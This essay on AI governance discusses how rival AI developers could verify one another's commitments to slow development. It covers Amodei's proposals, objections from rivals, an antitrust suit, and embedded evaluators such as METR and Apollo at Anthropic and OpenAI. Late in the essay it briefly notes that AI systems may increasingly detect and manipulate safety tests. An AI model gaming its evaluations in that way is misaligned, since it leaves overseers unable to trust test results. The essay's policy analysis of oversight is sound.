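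Offering to admit a few evaluators was a sensible first move for a company whose conditional promises lacked evidence. It was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so Anthropic would have lost little if nobody had followed. But because the offer meant giving up so little, it was also weak evidence that Anthropic would slow down when that meant giving up a lot. Amodei describes the evaluators' job in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* as checking whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, but in September there was no agreed limit on the pace of development for them to check.

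Amodei set a stricter condition for an agreement with China. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he says the agreement must either be impossible to evade undetected or be limited enough that a breach "would not be militarily existential". Verification can help meet the confidence threshold by making each side more confident that the other will comply, while a limited agreement lowers the threshold by reducing what a side loses if it complies alone.

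Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few clearly dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons. He ranks testing before release as the next easiest, followed by a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and then a general slowdown or pause. A country might well keep to a ban on dangerous uses whatever its rival did, for much the same reasons that Nixon gave up biological weapons. A general pause would be more like giving up chemical weapons, because a country would be less willing to do it alone.

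### Rivals who did not accept the standard

Some smaller developers objected to the standard itself, and would have objected even if they had been assured that others would comply. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, who estimates that its model is about six months behind the best, told WKAR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst of Cohere, a Canadian developer, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of a few large laboratories.

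These objections are strongest against a freeze that holds every company in its place, which Amodei did not propose. A limit that applied only to the leaders would let the others catch up, just as the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model lets its rival catch up by waiting. But the legislation Amodei outlined in November would cover companies both at and near the frontier, and a developer six months behind could reasonably fear that it would be covered.

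President Trump made two objections. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX", which rejects the reason for having a standard. He also said that only China was happy about the proposed slowdown. This second objection is a fear of complying alone, which verification might ease. China Daily, a state newspaper, complained that the Americans were drafting rules for a club before announcing who could join.

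A week after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

If a court accepted this argument, companies could still act on an unconditional reason to slow down, but rivals with conditional reasons could not safely tell one another "I will if you will." However, the alleged agreement consists largely of public statements, and a court might decide that chief executives who praise the same essay have not agreed to anything. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to permit some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need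 to wait for an exemption to begin. He was probably right about evaluators, since a company can give them access without consulting its rivals.

### What had the companies done by December?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators began with less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

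OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors had to inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them and was not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen its arrangements with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this voluntary step but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise.

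That judgement seems fair, and it shows how hard matching a rival is when the two sides have not defined what they are matching. More than 100 researchers and practitioners had tried to supply a definition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose the limits of their access. The last condition matters most to a rival, because a favourable report should raise its confidence much less if the assessors could not speak freely to employees.

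METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors. An organisation that assesses both companies could partly fill the role of the mediator in the electronic mail game, who informs both players in the same way. But it would need similar access to both companies and permission to publish its findings.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but announced that Anthropic was slowing down in some respects. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment, although small research projects continued. It would also try waiting 14 days after training a new leading model before using it to help build a more capable successor. Amodei wants legislation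 to require every leading developer to wait about 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic took these steps without waiting for evidence about its rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, had kept the appendix on competitors, so Anthropic went further in practice than its conditional commitments clearly required. But its voluntary wait is only about a fifth as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. The United States similarly unilaterally gave up the weapons it could most easily do without and kept the others until its rival agreed to disarm. A few months of conduct cannot show whether Anthropic would keep to a long delay while its rivals pulled ahead.

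Others thought that slowing down was not enough. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. An effectively enforced ban could assure every developer that the others were complying, but covering foreign developers would still require an agreement between governments.

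### What could anyone verify about AI development?

Large-scale computing is probably the easiest thing to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used in a training run. Because the parties distrust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. A large training run, like a chemical stockpile, needs a great deal of equipment, which is hard to hide.

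AI research is more like biological weapons work, because finding a better training method may take only a small experiment, and the same chips can run permitted and forbidden projects. The proposal would ban dangerous research by law, but a country could obey the limit on computation and still secretly find ways to get more out of the computation it is allowed.

Evaluators inside a company can see many things that chip inspectors would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company as well as the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use and how it responds to worrying behaviour. But evaluators can only work inside companies that let them in, so they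 are little help in checking a rival that refuses.

Even full access would not reveal everything about the model. Anthropic warns in its February policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A chemical firm that runs a good toxicity test learns whether its compound is poisonous, but an AI developer could run every test in the standard and still not know whether its model was safe. Anthropic also acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, so a rule that requires a "strong argument" for safety leaves room for honest disagreement.

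Rivals who need to check one another may therefore do better with a cruder rule, such as a sixty-day wait before using a new model to build its successor. An evaluator with complete logs could tell whether a company had waited, even if nobody could agree on how dangerous the model was.
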